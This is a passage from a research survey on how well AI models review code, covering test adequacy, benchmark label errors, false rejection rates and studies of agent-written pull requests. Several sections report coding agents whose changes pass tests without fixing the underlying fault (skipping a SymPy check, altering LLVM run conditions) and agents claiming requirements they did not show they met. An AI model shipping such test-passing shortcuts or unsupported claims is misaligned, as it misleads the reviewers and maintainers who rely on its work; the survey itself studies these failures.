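Labels make minor style remarks easier to ignore. CodeRabbit, for example, marks them as "nitpick" and suspected bugs as "potential issue" (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*).

Model reviews also don't reliably reflect human reviewers' preferences. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers into tests that fail on the submitted code and pass once the comment is addressed. Four review tools then reviewed the same pull requests, and a coding agent revised the code according to each tool's review. The revised code passed 31% to 38% of the 42 tests that run the code and 16% to 31% of the 192 that inspect its text or structure, for instance to see whether it uses a particular pattern.

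The lower scores on structure may understate the tools' ability, because some tests accept only the human reviewer's own solution. In one case the reviewer wanted a different type of text field, and a tool failed because it suggested a higher length limit instead. The tools also differ in how much they report. Claude Code and Codex each led to 16 passes on the tests that run code, but Claude Code led to 59 passes on the structural tests and Codex to 31. Codex made about a quarter as many comments as Claude Code, so it may have detected more structural problems than it reported.

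### Finding the case that nobody tested

A reviewer checking tests has to notice when changed behaviour has no test, name the missing case, and judge whether the existing tests would fail if the code were wrong.

Software can mostly find missing tests without a model. A coverage tool records which lines run during the tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) uses this measurement to check whether any test runs agent-written code. In the shop example, the developer's test runs every line of `cancel_order` except the one that refuses to cancel a shipped order. A coverage report would mark that line, and a reviewer could ask for a test with a shipped order.

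Coverage can't reveal a case that the code doesn't handle. Nothing in `cancel_order` deals with an unknown order number, so there is no untested line to mark. *LM2Alloy* (2026) found a similar bug in the Flipper library, which should have rejected duplicate names but didn't check for them. The bug was discovered after a model wrote the library's rules in Alloy, a formal specification language, as a step towards writing tests.

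*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses a model to link each test to the written requirements it exercises. In its main example, two tests run every line of a function but leave one of three requirements untested. A third test exposes the bug without running any additional lines. Linking tests to requirements can therefore reveal a missing test that a line-coverage tool cannot. However, the method needs written requirements, and *LM2Alloy* tried its approach on only two libraries.

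### Would the test fail if the code were wrong?

The shop developer's test might look like this:

```
def test_cancel_order():
    order = create_order(total=40, paid_with="card")
    cancel_order(order.id)
    assert orders.find(order.id).status == "cancelled"
```

The last line is the test's only check. The test runs the line that sends the money to the wrong place but doesn't check where the money went. The table shows the results that this check and two alternatives would give if the code refunded the card, gave store credit or returned no money.

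| Check at the end of the test | Refund to card | Store credit | No money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is marked "cancelled" | passes | passes | passes |
| The shop called the payment provider once | passes | passes | fails |
| The card received 40 | passes | fails | fails |

Only the last check tests the refund. The middle one is easy to mistake for a refund test because it involves the payment provider.

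Mutation testing automates this kind of comparison. As *WITNESS* (2025) explains, it makes many slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research in which detecting mutants correlated with detecting real faults, while coverage was not strongly correlated with how well tests find faults once the number of tests was held constant.

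But mutation testing takes the submitted code as its standard. If the developer had added a check that the customer received 40 in store credit, the test would score well by detecting many mutants, even though it checked for the wrong result. This risk is greatest when a model writes both the code and the tests. Hamidi (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected more than 6,000 faulty programs written by five models and automatically generated tests for them. The tests often triggered the faulty behaviour, but their checks failed to catch it, and detection rates were often near zero. Choosing tests by mutation score was only slightly better than choosing them by coverage.

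A model can help by looking for a faulty program that the tests would accept. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model receives a problem, a correct solution and some tests, and must write a faulty version that passes the tests. A larger set of tests then confirms that the version is faulty. Showing the model the tests reduced the computation needed for each confirmed fault. A reviewer could use the same idea to show the shop's developer that the test accepts store credit. But the experiment began with a correct solution, which the reviewer of a new pull request doesn't have.

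### Merged fixes and the tests that came with them

Weak tests get through review in practice. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make open-source software faster, in pull requests up to October 2025. The agents changed tests in 37% of these attempts, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark.

The researchers rebuilt 30 merged fixes that had changed a test, and timed each program before and after the fix on three sizes of workload. On the largest workload, 18 fixes delivered the claimed improvement, three sped up the program by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

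They also ran each fix's tests on the old, unfixed code. The tests could run in 28 cases and passed in 17 of them. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. One test written specifically for speed, for the build tool Rsbuild, was useless because it allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds.

A faster program should give the same output as before, so a test of its output should pass on both versions, and it can still catch a change that breaks something. The 17 results therefore don't mean that the tests were worthless. However, in 14 of the 30 fixes, the tests missed changes in behaviour that the pull request didn't mention, because they didn't include the affected inputs. For example, a new search method in a Java library could miss an entry if a program had added the entries in descending order.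 Measuring coverage would have done little to reveal these gaps, since the tests ran 89% of the relevant changed lines in the median fix.

Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to build and measure. Such fixes tend to be small, and the researchers warn that small fixes may fail more often than larger ones. The study also examined only the tests that agents wrote, not whether a model reviewer would have spotted their weaknesses.

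Still, it suggests an easy check for bug fixes and speed-ups, which is to run the new tests on the old code. This wouldn't help with a new feature such as `cancel_order`, because the test would fail simply because the old code has no such function. The reviewer would have to introduce a fault on purpose instead. Reviewing agents that can run code could do either, though in CRBugBench they seldom ran anything.

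### What reviewers' comments on tests show

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 directly measure review comments about tests. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, based on 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Agents proposed 88,011 specific code edits, and 833 of them, just under 1%, concerned testing. Developers adopted 7.6% of the testing edits, compared with 16.6% of all the agents' edits.

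The way Zhong and colleagues measured adoption may explain part of that difference. They counted an edit as adopted only if the developer changed the exact line it was attached to, but a missing test often belongs in a different file. Their figures also leave out advice that agents gave only in words.

Human reviewers do comment on testing when agents write the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which testing, documentation and code style were among 12 recurring themes. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, respondents wanted evidence beyond passing automatic checks. Neither study had a list of the actual testing gaps, so neither can show how many missing or ineffective tests reviewers overlooked.

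## Can a model tell whether a short program meets its written requirement?

Besides checking style and tests, a reviewer has to compare the code with the written request. In the simplest version of this task, a model is given only a short function and a few sentences about what the function should do. Models initially rejected about half of the programs considered correct. A replication in November 2026 found that newer models do much better, and that many of the supposedly correct programs they rejected were wrong.

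### The original finding

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 737 pairs of short Python programs. In each pair, one program meets a written requirement and the other fails to meet it because of a bug. The pairs come from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

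Each model reviewed the programs under three prompts. With the shortest, it only had to answer yes or no. With a longer one, it also had to explain its answer, and with the longest, it had to explain any "no" and then fix the code. The models could not run any code.

Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive answer, so their "false negative" is a false rejection, meaning a correct program that the model judged wrong. Averaged over models and collections, false rejection was 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt and 60.7% with the explain-and-fix prompt, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The explain-and-fix prompt made the models stricter but not more accurate, because the 3.6-point gain on buggy programs was smaller than the 18.8-point loss on correct ones. The effect varied a lot between models. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false rejection rose by 52 points to 87.9%, while Claude Sonnet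 4.5's rose by less than four points.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them. The examples in this table are hypothetical objections to a correct function that sums the even numbers in a list.

| Reason for rejecting correct code | Share | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a logic error, often without an input that shows it | 48.2% | "The algorithm misses some cases." |
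| Invents a requirement | 14.1% | "It should refuse negative numbers." |
| Claims an error at a boundary | 13.2% | "The loop skips the last number." |
| Misreads the requirement | 11.7% | "It should add the numbers in even positions." |

The models usually rejected programs for supposedly giving wrong results, and rarely for style or speed. But these shares assume that every program labelled correct really is correct. If a model found a real bug in one of them, its explanation would still count as an unfounded claim under Jin and Chen's scheme.

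### "Correct" programs that were wrong

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. It reused the original programs and prompts, added Java translations of the HumanEval problems, and checked whether the labels were right.

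The check soon found that the MBPP tests in Jin and Chen's released data had never run. Each has roughly this form:

```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([1, 2, 4]) == 6
    assert candidate([3, 5]) == 0
    assert candidate([]) == 0
```

The test code puts its three assertions in a function called `check` but never calls it, so the assertions never run. Every MBPP program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the "correct" programs passed and none of the buggy ones did.

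MBPP also counts the same mistake several times. Its 533 pairs contain only 91 different correct programs, so rejecting one of them counts as about six false rejections on average. More than half of the distinct buggy programs (277 of 528) did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which reviewers were told to ignore. With the indentation repaired, 28 of these programs were identical to an apparently correct one, so models that followed the instructions and accepted them were marked wrong.

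Farrag next ran every program against the strongest public tests and dropped those whose labels the tests did not confirm. This audited set has 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Some of the 424 were still wrong. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

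To find more such cases, Farrag examined all 135 "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. Earlier checks had shown 38 of them to be faulty, and Farrag found another 39. For 29 of those 39, a model that rejected the program had identified the defect. In total, Farrag found defects in 79 of the 424 programs, and the adjudicated labels exclude them.

The table shows how false rejection changed at each step.

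| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

### Better models or better labels?

Under the explain-and-fix prompt and the original scoring, the newer models' rejection rate for programs labelled correct was 40 percentage points lower than the original models' rate. Correcting the labels lowered it by another 14 points.

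Neither step isolates a single cause. Farrag changed the models, the sampling settings, the system prompt and how the models were accessed all at once, so the 40-point change is their combined effect. The later steps also add Java programs and average the results differently. Nobody has rescored the original models' answers with the corrected labels, so it is unclear how much of their 60.7% came from faulty programs that they were right to reject.

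Asking for an explanation and a fix still increased false rejection, but by far fewer points. The increase was 5.4 points on the audited labels, close to the five points that Farrag had decided in advance would matter in practice, and 2.2 points on the adjudicated labels. The proportional increase was about as large as before. Asking for an explanation and a fix multiplied false rejection by 1.45 in the original study and by about 1.6 on the adjudicated labels.

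The rates of 3.7% and 5.9% may be slightly too low because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that models had rejected, and faulty programs that every model accepted still count as correct. They may also be too high because 29 programs with ambiguous requirements appear to have stayed in the correct group, and rejecting one of those isn't clearly a mistake. The rates also depend on treating a program as faulty if it fails only at a numeric limit, for example when an integer is too large for Java to store. Counting such programs as correct raises the rates to 5.0% and 8.7%.

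### Planted bugs and natural ones

Under both prompts, the models accepted programs with planted bugs about 1% of the time. The 79 faulty programs that had passed as correct give a rough idea of how the models handle defects that nobody planted. Farrag's counts imply that the six models accepted these programs in about 189 of 474 reviews (40%) under the explain-and-fix prompt. The rate falls to about 30% without the programs that fail only at numeric limits. The models probably miss a larger share of natural defects than these rates suggest, because Farrag found most of the 79 programs by examining what models had rejected.

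Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8% of the 424 audited "correct" programs under the explain-and-fix prompt, compared with 18.6% for Haiku 5.5. Asking for the explanation and fix added 1.9 points to Opus's rate and 7.8 to Haiku's. Opus rejected about 16 programs in total, so it must have accepted at least 63 of the 79 faulty ones. Its low rate therefore comes partly from missing or excusing real defects, not just from avoiding false rejections. It may have treated the inputs that break those programs as too unusual to matter, as a human reviewer might.

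Farrag also tested an agent that could run code, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, on 300 HumanEval programs. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18.2%. The six models without tools wrongly rejected an average of 8.8% on the same collection. Some of the 26 may have real defects, because this comparison uses the audited labels.

The agent almost never ran the program under review, so running code could hardly have prevented its false rejections. It ran commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in a rejection. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. The agent seems to have decided that the code was wrong and then used its tools to check the fix.

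### Hardware code

Models make the same lopsided errors on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 114 pairs of short Verilog modules. Simulation confirmed that one module in each pair meets the written specification and the other doesn't. Most of the bugs are real mistakes that models made when writing Verilog.

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. False rejection ranged from 2% to 59%, with several older models doing worst. These six models show the range:

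| Model | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

As in Jin and Chen's study, models invented requirements, here about timing or how a circuit resets. They also misapplied Verilog's rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier on the grounds that shifting a four-bit number would cut off the upper bits, but Verilog widens the number to fit its eight-bit destination. Other models rejected modules for using legal features of SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language.

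Faulty labels also distorted these results until Mahmud removed six pairs in which the "buggy" module failed only because of a quirk of the simulation. Those six pairs had accounted for half of the apparently missed bugs. One remaining module is labeled "correct" but contradicts its specification, and all 12 models rejected it.

Mahmud's data also suggest that planted bugs are too easy to find. For the 42 designs that have both a real bug and a planted one in the benchmark, the models missed the real bug 28 times out of 504 and the planted bug 9 times out of 504. A planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, such as a comparison sign. Mahmud suggests that a model's own mistakes are harder to see because they are in code that the model generated to look right.

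### Explaining before or after the verdict

Asking for an explanation makes reviews worse, probably because Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first. Working through a problem usually helps a model, but here the explanation comes too late to inform the verdict. The request for an explanation can still influence the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before answering. The explain-and-fix prompt gives further instructions only for a "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer.

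Mahmud tested the order of verdict and reason on three models that answer without lengthy reasoning: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. Moving the reason before the verdict raised their accuracy by 7.9 points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step, while still giving the verdict first, lowered it by 1.3 points. Doing both raised it by 13.2 points. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

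When models gave the verdict before the reason, they sometimes contradicted themselves. Gemma 4, for example, approved a circuit, then explained that it computed the opposite of what the specification required and concluded that it was buggy. Mahmud found 15 such responses, and putting the reason first corrected all of them. Doing so made little difference to models that already reason at length before they answer, which may partly explain why the longer prompt had a smaller effect in Farrag's study than in the original.

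*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, fits this account. It tested two prompts that ask for no fix and put the verdict last. In one, the model lists what the requirement demands and checks the code against each item. In the other, it describes what the program should do and what the code does, then compares the two. In 14 of 18 comparisons, three models from 2024 and early 2025 accepted more correct programs with these prompts than with the verdict-only prompt. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct HumanEval programs rose from 52.4% to as much as 85.4%. But the study measured acceptance only on correct programs, so the new prompts may also have led the models to accept more buggy ones.

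### The proposed fix as evidence

A proposed fix can be run, unlike an explanation, and Jin and Chen used this to build a fix-guided filter. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs the original and fixed programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that another model generates from the requirement. The results determine whether the rejection stands.

| What happens | What it suggests | Final verdict |
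|---|---|---|
| Both versions pass and give the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| The submitted program passes and the fix fails | The fix broke working code | Accept |
| The submitted program fails and the fix passes | The fix repaired a real fault | Reject |
| Both versions fail | The extra tests or the fix may be wrong | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; reject if the result is still unclear |

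In the original study, the filter cut the average false rejection rate under the explain-and-fix prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any model on any collection.

The filter helped less in Farrag's replication. It reversed 62 of 195 rejections of audited "correct" Python programs, which lowered the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. In 39 of those cases, the fix behaved exactly like the submitted program, and in the other 23 it failed where the submitted program didn't.

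However, the filter was often right to uphold a rejection. In 82 cases, the program and its fix gave different outputs on at least one generated input. Farrag compared these outputs with the written requirement, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the "correct" program in two. The filter had found bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. The filter also reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs not shown to be faulty.

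A team writing new code rarely has hidden tests that define the right answer, so Farrag ran the filter with only the examples printed in the requirement. The false rejection rate was again 8.6%. The broken MBPP tests did more harm. With them, the filter reversed 19 correct rejections of buggy programs, compared with 11 when the assertions ran.

### Showing the reviewer test results

A simpler way to use execution is to run the requirement's examples on the submitted program and show the model the results. Farrag found that this lowered false rejection by 1.5 points and false acceptance by half a point on the audited labels. On the adjudicated labels, false rejection fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Passing a few examples is weak evidence that a program handles other inputs correctly, so it gives the model no reason to withdraw a rejection based on a suspected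 fault elsewhere.

More decisive tests have a much larger effect. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed changes that coding agents had made to real Python projects. When the reviewers saw the results of the projects' official tests instead of organised but unchecked notes, five of the six caught more faulty changes and rejected fewer good ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B judged all 122 changes correctly. But the official tests also determined which changes counted as correct, so the reviewers had to do little more than repeat the result. Guo and colleagues present this as an upper limit, not a method teams could use.

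### Repairing faulty code and damaging good code

When a model correctly rejects a buggy short program, its advice is usually good. In Farrag's study, the proposed fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of 3,643 such reviews. On the two strongest sets of tests, the figure was 85.1%. According to model judges, 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect.

Jin and Chen had reported much worse explanations, which named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and collection. That measure seems too harsh. In their example, a function that counts digits stops its loop when the remaining number is 12 instead of 0. The model identified that condition and explained that it ended the loop too early. Jin and Chen counted this as a misdiagnosis because the model described the bug as missing logic, while the label was "value misuse".

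Fixes to correct programs are riskier. Of 406 fixes that Farrag's six models proposed for audited programs labelled "correct", 17.5% failed the tests or did not run. After excluding programs that turned out to be faulty, the failure rate was 28.9% (35 of 121, 95% interval 14% to 44%). A false rejection can do harm even without a proposed fix. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents falsely told that their finished work was faulty damaged it in up to 60% of runs.

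How much a second model helps depends on how good the original code was. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions and returned a final program for each one, without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken |
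|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Opus 4.7's worse, because only ten of Opus 4.7's solutions needed repair, while 106 were already correct and could be broken. The reviewers in this experiment had to return a whole program. A reviewer that only comments lets the developer reject a bad fix, although checking it takes time.

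### Beyond short programs

These results come from programs a reviewer can read in a minute or two. The longest module in Mahmud's benchmark has 134 lines, and the Python programs are single functions that need no other code. The requirement covers almost everything the program must do. Many of the problems have been public for years, so the models may have seen the reference solutions in training. In Mahmud's benchmark, models did better on the older, public modules than on newer ones, though the newer ones are also longer.

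In a real project, a change can look right because the missing part isn't in the diff. Guo and colleagues studied a change that was supposed to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. The agent added a check that the value was one of those two, along with a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the code still accepted 1.

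Of the 154 changes by GPT-5.4 in their main set, 101 were faulty, most often because they left out required behaviour. The information given to a reviewer affected its errors much more than in Farrag's study. Given only the diff, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine changes with omissions in a small development set. Given organised but unchecked notes about what might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty changes in the same set but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

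Guo and colleagues then replaced the official tests with checks that a team could run, including automatically generated tests that had to fail on the old code. On 121 changes by GPT-5.4, this system caught 76% of the faulty ones and rejected 66% of the good ones. Most of the false rejections occurred when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewing model had to decide. The reviewing models were weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current tools may perform differently. But these rates are far above the 5.9% that Farrag measured on short functions.

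## Why is it harder to check the intent of a real pull request?

In a real project, unlike a short exercise, reviewers have to piece the requirement together from an issue (a bug report or request filed with the project), the discussion below it and the pull request's description. Some of it may exist only in somebody's head. The checklist in *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) includes acceptance criteria, software versions and effects on existing users, all of which a short request can leave out.

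A pull request's description is a less reliable guide to intent than it seems, because whoever wrote the code usually wrote the description too. If a coding agent misreads the issue, its description will probably repeat the mistake. Agents also often state a requirement without showing that they met it. The tool in *VeeReview* (2026) found no matching evidence for 71.6% of the requirements it could classify in agents' pull requests, although human labellers often disagreed about this category.

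Missing behaviour is especially easy to overlook. Suppose the shop wants cancelled items to go back on sale. Nothing in `cancel_order` does this, so a reviewer has no faulty line to comment on. Guo and colleagues studied 101 faulty changes by GPT-5.4, and 76 of them left something out. They also tested models on 137 submissions with no code changes. Given only the issue and an empty diff, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 64 of them, while GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 126.

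### One refund, three requests

The developer's code gives store credit to a customer who cancels. Whether that is a mistake depends on how somebody worded the request.

| Version | Written request | What the request tells a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Customers can cancel until the order ships. The refund goes to the original payment method." | The code is wrong |
| Vague | "Customers can cancel until the order ships and get their money back." | The code is probably wrong |
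| Silent | "Customers can cancel until the order ships." | Nothing about refunds |

A reviewer who has the explicit request can reject the change and quote the sentence it violates. A model that has this sentence and still approves the code has reasoned badly.

A reviewer has to look beyond the vague request to work out what it means. "Money back" normally means money, but some shops also use it for store credit. The reviewer could check what happens when a customer returns a delivered order, or read the terms shown at checkout. If both provide for a refund to the card, that is strong evidence against store credit.

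The same search helps when the request doesn't specify how to refund a cancellation, but it is less conclusive. The shop may refund returned goods to the card and still prefer store credit for cancellations, perhaps to avoid card fees. A reviewer who rejects the code would be inventing a requirement, as models often did with short programs, while one who approves it would be assuming that anything the request doesn't mention is fine.

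The pull request's description could make intent even harder to check. If it reads "refunds the customer as store credit", it matches the code, and a reviewer who treats it as the requirement is only checking that the code does what the developer decided.

### Does the linked issue help?

*Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the issue and the description help models review code. Its benchmark, ContextCRBench, links code changes from 90 popular projects to the issues they were meant to fix. Eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 reviewed 1,080 pieces of changed code, first with the code alone and then with various kinds of extra material.

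In one task, the models judged the quality of each piece, and the correct answer depended on whether it had been merged. Adding the issue and description to the diff raised F1 from 36% to 64%, averaged over the four closed models. Adding the surrounding code instead raised it to only 52%. Hu and colleagues conclude that understanding the purpose of a change matters more for this task than seeing more of the code.

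The accuracy figures undermine that conclusion. Accuracy rose from 28% to 50%, but half of the pieces were merged and half were not, so random guessing would also score 50%. Always giving the positive answer would produce an F1 of 67%, slightly higher than the models scored with all that text. The initial accuracy of 28% is much worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the labels, the scoring or the way the models had to answer.

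The issue had only small effects on the other tasks. When the models had to pick the line that a human reviewer had commented on, adding the issue raised the closed models' first-guess success from 16.4% to 18.9%, while the open models' fell from 20.1% to 19.8%. All eight models are now old, so ContextCRBench is weak evidence of how well current reviewers use an issue.

Guo and colleagues found a much larger benefit from more specific text. They took correct changes and removed one necessary piece from each. In the 15 hardest cases, the code still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions without help and all of them when a note named the missing piece. Llama 3.1 8B went from 7% to 100%. It seems that even a weak model can check code against a precise criterion and that the hard part is working out what the criterion should be, which is a good argument for writing acceptance criteria down.

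A model's guesses about what information might be missing are a poor substitute for the information itself. When Guo and colleagues gave three reviewers 61 correct changes with organised but unchecked notes of this kind, the reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of the changes. Llama rejected 37, while GPT-4.1 mostly answered "uncertain".

### Passing the tests and missing the point

Tests don't always capture everything people wanted, so a change can pass them and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined how often this happens, using changes by three coding agents from 2024 and early 2025. All the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for fairness. A model then wrote extra tests meant to give different results on the agent's change and on the fix that the project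 had accepted.

The extra tests exposed a difference in behaviour in 29.6% of the test-passing changes. Some of these differences may be acceptable, since an issue can allow several behaviours. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing changes by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. If that share holds for the rest, about one in twelve of all test-passing changes was certainly wrong in a way that the extra tests could reveal.

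One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that creating a point with ordinary coordinates sometimes failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The library's check for imaginary numbers went wrong when the user had switched automatic evaluation off. The accepted fix corrected the check. The agent's change skipped the check in that mode, which removed the error but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates. The user hadn't specified that the library should still reject those points, because anyone would take that for granted.

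In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an expert reviewed models' fixes for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, after the fixes had passed every test. Some used the same shortcut, leaving the faulty component as it was and changing the conditions under which it runs.

Stronger tests catch more of these changes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to cover code that the original tests never reached and to catch deliberately wrong solutions that those tests had missed. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing changes from the 30 best agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But a stricter test can also require something that nobody asked for. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details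 of the accepted fix.

Human judgement is another possible standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 changes by models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without telling them who had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between maintainers.

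The maintainers rejected that half for several reasons, not only missed intent. Some changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others had poor style or ignored the project's standards. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The maintainers' own standard was also unreliable, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged.

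### Can a model catch these changes?

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 90 agent-written changes to Django, all of which pass the original SWE-bench tests. The paper classed 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct, based on the stricter tests and a later check of every label. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings. The models had the issue and the whole repository, and could write and run their own tests. They were told to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

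In Shen and colleagues' study, the models accepted between 45% (Opus at high effort) and 78% (Haiku at low effort) of the wrong changes but rejected only 6% to 20% of the correct ones. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite imbalance, with their automated system rejecting 66% of good changes. Much of the difference comes from the set-ups. Guo and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models, and their faulty changes failed the ordinary tests, while those in Shen and colleagues' study had already passed them. The instructions probably matter too, because giving a reviewer notes about possible omissions encourages it to reject, while telling it to reject only for problems that matter encourages it to accept.

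Many of the acceptances may be reasonable, even though a 45% acceptance rate looks very poor. Shen and colleagues had another copy of Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checks.

| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong changes | Accepted by Opus at high effort | Accepted across all models and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 | 31% |
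| Unclear | 14 | 7 | 56% |
| No | 32 | 17 | 65% |
| No test fails (found wrong by reading) | 3 | 0 | 56% |

Opus did well on the six changes where the issue was clear, but six is too few to establish a rate, and no person checked how the changes were sorted. Even without the 32 changes in the "no" row, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23.

When the model accepted a wrong change, it had often found the problem but didn't consider it a reason to reject. In the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the written comments named the defect that made the change wrong in 111 cases and partly named it in another 64. They raised no concern in 106.

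The false rejections were also mostly disputes about scope. Of the 27, 18 pointed to a real defect that the accepted fix also has, and five to a real defect outside what the issue asked for. Only one claimed a defect that doesn't occur. The older models in Jin and Chen's study often saw errors that seemingly weren't there. These reviewers usually had the facts right, but their view of what the change was supposed to cover didn't match the label. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the models under test, classified these comments, again without a human check.

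Opus caught 11 more wrong changes at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. In all three models, most of the improvement from low to high effort came on changes where the issue may not have required the tested behaviour. Greater effort may therefore have made the models stricter about unwritten requirements as well as better at finding bugs.

Remembering the accepted fix didn't help either. Opus was given only the issue text, and for 38 of 67 issues it could reproduce every line of the fix that the text didn't already contain. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong changes for issues whose fix it remembered fully and 31% for those whose fix it remembered partly. It may have compared the change with the remembered fix and approved anything similar, though the fully remembered issues may also have been harder to review.

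### Bad reasoning or missing information?

If a careful newcomer could have reached the right answer from the same files, a reviewer who gets it wrong has reasoned badly or not looked hard enough. The Django change in Guo and colleagues' study is one example, because anyone who knows Python could discover why it still accepted the number 1. The SymPy change is another, because the existing check shows that the library doesn't allow imaginary coordinates.

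In other cases, no reviewer could deduce what the test requires. Shen and colleagues relabelled seven changes from wrong to correct because the failing test checked for a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message.

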